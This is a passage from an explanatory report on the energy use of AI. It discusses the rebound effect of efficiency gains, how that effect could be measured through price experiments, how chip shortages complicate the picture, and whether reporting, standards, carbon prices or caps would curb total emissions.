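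The growth is small compared with global emissions. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, or 2 percent of emissions from electricity. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that global emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to the agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*.

### Did efficiency cause the growth?

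Energy per task has fallen while total energy use has risen, as we would expect from a rebound effect. But we would see the same pattern if people used AI more because the models had improved, or because companies had added AI to products people already used. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) notes that Google's energy per Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a year, yet the company has warned that adding AI to its products may make its emissions harder to cut. We can't tell from either fact how many prompts people would have sent without the efficiency gain.

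A price cut on an unchanged model would give better evidence. Suppose a provider runs a model more efficiently, halving both its energy use per query and its price. Over the next three months, use of the model rises by 80 percent, while use of similar models with unchanged prices rises by 20 percent. The price cut then accounts for a factor of 1.8 / 1.2, or 1.5. With half the energy per query and 1.5 times as many queries, energy use is 75 percent of what it would have been. Half of the expected saving is lost, so the rebound is 50 percent. OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens that each model processes, so researchers could attempt this with real data.

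Researchers would have to check where the extra queries came from, because total use would not have grown if customers had only switched from a competitor. A provider could avoid this problem by offering lower prices to randomly chosen customers and recording everything they use, but it would probably keep the results to itself.

Price experiments would also miss people who use AI for free or pay a fixed monthly fee, since an extra query costs them nothing. For them, rebound would come from the provider's decisions, such as raising usage limits or turning on reasoning mode by default once it can afford to. The best evidence would be internal records showing that the company made the change because running the model had become cheaper.

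The chip shortage also makes it harder to tell whether efficiency lowers total energy use. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. If a provider has more requests than its chips can handle, halving the chip time per request lets it answer twice as many on the same chips, which use about as much electricity as before. The formula gives a rebound of 100 percent, but total electricity use in this case depends on the number of chips. Efficiency would raise that total only if higher profits led companies to order more chips than they otherwise would.

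*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* predicts that even if hardware became 10 times and software 1,000 times more efficient, companies would spend the gains on longer reasoning and wider use. Recent growth in energy use makes that plausible, but the published totals don't show how much of the growth efficiency caused. They would fit a rebound (the share of expected savings offset by increased use) of 40 percent, which would still leave more than half of the savings, or one of 200 percent, which would raise total energy use.

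### Whether reporting matters if the total keeps rising

Reporting can be useful even if total energy use keeps growing. A company choosing between two models needs to know which one uses less energy for its work, and a student needs to know whether they can afford to repeat an experiment before trying. Luccioni and colleagues add that governments need data to hold developers to account and to base rules on evidence. They respond to the objection that competition requires secrecy by noting that food companies also compete but still print ingredients on their labels. The IEA wants more systematic disclosure because it has to forecast electricity demand.

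Some supporters make the stronger claim that reporting will itself reduce emissions. McGinness and colleagues compare it to keeping a food diary, which can lead people to eat better simply by recording what they eat, but they offer no evidence that reporting has a similar effect on researchers. Such an effect seems even less likely at a company whose customers never see the figures, as with the documentation under the AI Act.

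Critics argue that disclosure changes little unless something limits total energy use. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, says efficiency alone can't make AI sustainable and calls for governance as well. Yet it mostly asks conferences, model-sharing sites and funding agencies for more reporting. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) explains why policy proposals tend to favor reporting. It considers highly ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now and recommends environmental labels and voluntary coalitions instead.

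A minimum efficiency standard like the one the EU plans for data centres doesn't limit total energy use, since a company can meet it and then build twice as many data centres. A carbon price would weaken the rebound effect because less of the saving would reach customers as lower prices. A cap on electricity use would limit the total directly, and more efficient models would then let people do more with the same energy. To enforce a cap, a government would need metered figures from every site, and California's new law could start to provide them.
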